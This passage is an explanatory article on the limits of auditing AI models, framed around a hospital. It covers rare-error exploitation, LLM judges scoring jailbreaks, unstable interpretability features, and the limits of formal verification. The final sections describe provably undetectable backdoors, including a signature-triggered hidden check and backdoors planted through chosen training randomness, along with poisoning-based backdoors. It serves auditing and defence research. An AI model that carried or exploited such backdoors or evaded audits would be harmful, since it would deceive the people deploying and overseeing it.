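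An attacker can also exploit a model's ordinary errors without planting a backdoor. If the model fails on 1 in 2,000 invoices, it has about a 22% chance of passing a test of 3,000 invoices without an error. Someone with a copy of the model could try 10,000 invoices, find about five that cause errors, and send only those.

Restricting the outputs doesn't solve this problem, because the inputs are still almost unlimited. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The hospital can add tests written by skilled attackers, which are much better at finding weaknesses than random invoices. But those tests aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try, so passing 3,000 of them would not prove that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks will work.

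### Weak models are harder to score

Auditors often use another language model to judge a model's free-text answers. Pal compared such a judge's decisions on jailbreak attempts with a human reviewer's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from 0.71 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.91 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

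Across the 12 models, agreement between the judge and the human reviewer, measured by kappa, fell as the jailbreak success rate rose, with a correlation of −0.96. The models that were easiest to jailbreak therefore had the least reliable scores. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge counted too many successful jailbreaks or too few, and only one person reviewed the replies, checking about 80 per model.

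Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. In the study by Chang and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 1,200 jailbreak replies as refusals or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. They resolved their disagreements by discussion before comparing the labels with the judge's.

An auditor who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct for them. If s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, then

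true failure rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

If a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, and reports a failure rate of 5%, the corrected rate is about 4.5%. But the correction helps little when failures are very rare. Pal cites a false-positive rate of about 12% for a similar judge on its developers' own test set. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 3,000 answers would contain about three failures, and that judge would raise about 360 false alarms. The invoice reader avoids this problem because software can check its fields against the correct answers.

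### Reading a model's internals

Auditors could in principle look for dangerous behaviour in a model's calculations without waiting for a test to trigger it. But these calculations are hard to interpret because a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the model, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to translate the model's calculations into features that people can understand.

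One common type is a sparse autoencoder. At a given layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder approximates that list as

h ≈ Wf + b

where f is a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and W and b are numbers learned in training. Software labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. Another type, a transcoder, uses similar features to imitate a calculation within the layer.

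*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable these readings are. In its main example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features related to disease-causing cultures. After a small rewording that kept the meaning, the strongest features were related to workplace culture. An auditor relying on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

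They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording in five open-weight models. Each score below is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over the model's layers. A score of 0.66 means about 16 of the 20 features were on both lists, and 0.42 means about 12.

| Model | Parameters | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewording | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewording |
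|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 0.49 | 0.20 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

These results show no consistent advantage for smaller models. GPT-2, the smallest model, had the least stable readings with autoencoders but the most stable with transcoders. The autoencoders and transcoders came from different developers and differed in design, which could explain some of the variation. The models may also have processed the reworded sentences differently from the originals. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences in which one word was replaced with a synonym, so some changes in its features may have accurately reflected changes in its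 processing.

Ladner and Althoff also trained GPT-2's autoencoder to follow the model more closely when the wording changed. At the layer they examined, this reduced the largest error they could not rule out by about 90%. Even then, they could not prove that more than two or three of the top 20 features would survive every rewording they considered.

Methods that directly trace a model's own calculations don't yet work at the scale of frontier models, according to Ladner and Althoff, so researchers trace them through substitute networks such as transcoders. The study didn't test frontier models, so we can't tell from it whether their readings are more or less stable. Customers usually can't examine a hosted model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help people oversee frontier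 models are weakening.

### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input, while formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the property as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

where X is the set of inputs, f is the network and ψ is the requirement for its output. For an image classifier, X might contain every version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, and ψ might require the label to stay the same.

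Most verification tools calculate the range of values each neuron could produce and carry those ranges through the network. The ranges can quickly become too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One neuron calculates x₁ + x₂, another calculates x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that stores only each neuron's range will calculate a range of −4 to 4. Better tools also track how the neurons depend on the inputs, which takes more memory.

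If the ranges are still too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Checking both possibilities for each of 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid most of these cases, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

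The networks in an annual competition for these tools show how much the field has progressed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks including the following.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | About 4,000 | Every point in a region containing a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
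| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | The advised turn follows specified safety rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny change to an image doesn't change its label |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

VGGNet16 was the largest. The hospital's 3-billion-parameter language model would be about 22 times its size, and about 40,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer, whose design is closer to a language model's. The researchers who supplied the competition's vision transformers made them relatively shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Even a language model small enough to run on a phone is therefore far beyond what these tools can fully verify.

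The tools can still fail on much smaller problems. To build one of the competition's benchmarks, researchers ran a leading tool on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each question. It failed to settle about 5% of the questions overall, and 14% of those about the hardest network. The tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers.

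More hardware helps only up to a point. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split verification between two GPUs and nearly halved the memory each needed for a simple network. On a deeper network, the same method produced limits that were off by as much as 792, which were still technically valid but useless for most proofs. A second method gave the same limits as a single GPU but cut peak memory by only 34% to 39%. Neither method stops the number of cases from growing exponentially.

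### Proofs about language models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers whose only task was to find the largest number in a list. They found that a better understanding of how a model worked led to shorter proofs and to proven minimums closer to the model's actual accuracy. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended a different method to the first two layers of GPT-2. In one test of the first layer, which allowed only very small changes to the layer's inputs, the method certified 85.4% of the queries, compared with 0.2% for a standard tool.

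Language also makes it hard to state what a proof should cover. "Change no pixel by more than 1/255" is a precise rule, but no equally precise rule covers every sentence with the same meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning. It predicts that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. For the hospital, "never give a wrong dose" would still be hard to express precisely, because the correct dose depends on the patient.

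The competition's sentence classifiers show how limited a proof about language can be. A separate language model converts each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, and the tools examine only the small classifier that labels those points. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw a box around their points. A proof can show that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label, but an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside the box. The hospital could use a verified classifier as a filter, but the proof wouldn't cover the model that writes its letters.

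When a model's job is narrow, the hospital can more easily prove a limit on its losses. Programmers can use ordinary methods to check the code that enforces the invoice reader's payment limits. A proof that this code works establishes the most money a mistake could cost, though it doesn't show that the model reads invoices correctly.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious developer can hide some backdoors from any practical audit. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company can secretly tell an applicant how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

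Their first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature. The developer adds a hidden check that looks for a valid signature in small details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. An auditor who can send queries but can't see inside the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The researchers also showed that this kind of backdoor can survive further training.

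The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The developer follows the normal training method on the correct data, but secretly chooses some of its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. So a model's simplicity doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find a backdoor.

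These proofs assume that the attacker controls the model or its training, and doesn't just add documents to the data. They also assume that the auditor has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The first construction relies on the difficulty of forging a digital signature, and the second on the difficulty of problems such as finding a hidden pattern in what looks like random data. The proof for auditors with full access doesn't cover the transformers used as language models, so it doesn't show that such a backdoor could be hidden in the hospital's model.

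The result also limits what formal verification can achieve. Suppose a training method is meant to produce classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool, but a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A fast tool that could certify every honestly trained classifier would reject the backdoored ones, which would make the backdoor detectable. If the assumptions hold, no such tool can exist for that method.

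Backdoors planted through poisoned data are easier to work out. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

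Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they got more examples. When the trigger followed a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs full access to the model and about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. A hospital that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have those examples, and Kaneko's proof doesn't show how to detect one.

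Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process, for example by making the developer use random numbers that the customer supplies. The hospital can control the random numbers when it fine-tunes its own model, but it can't do so for a base model that somebody else has already trained.
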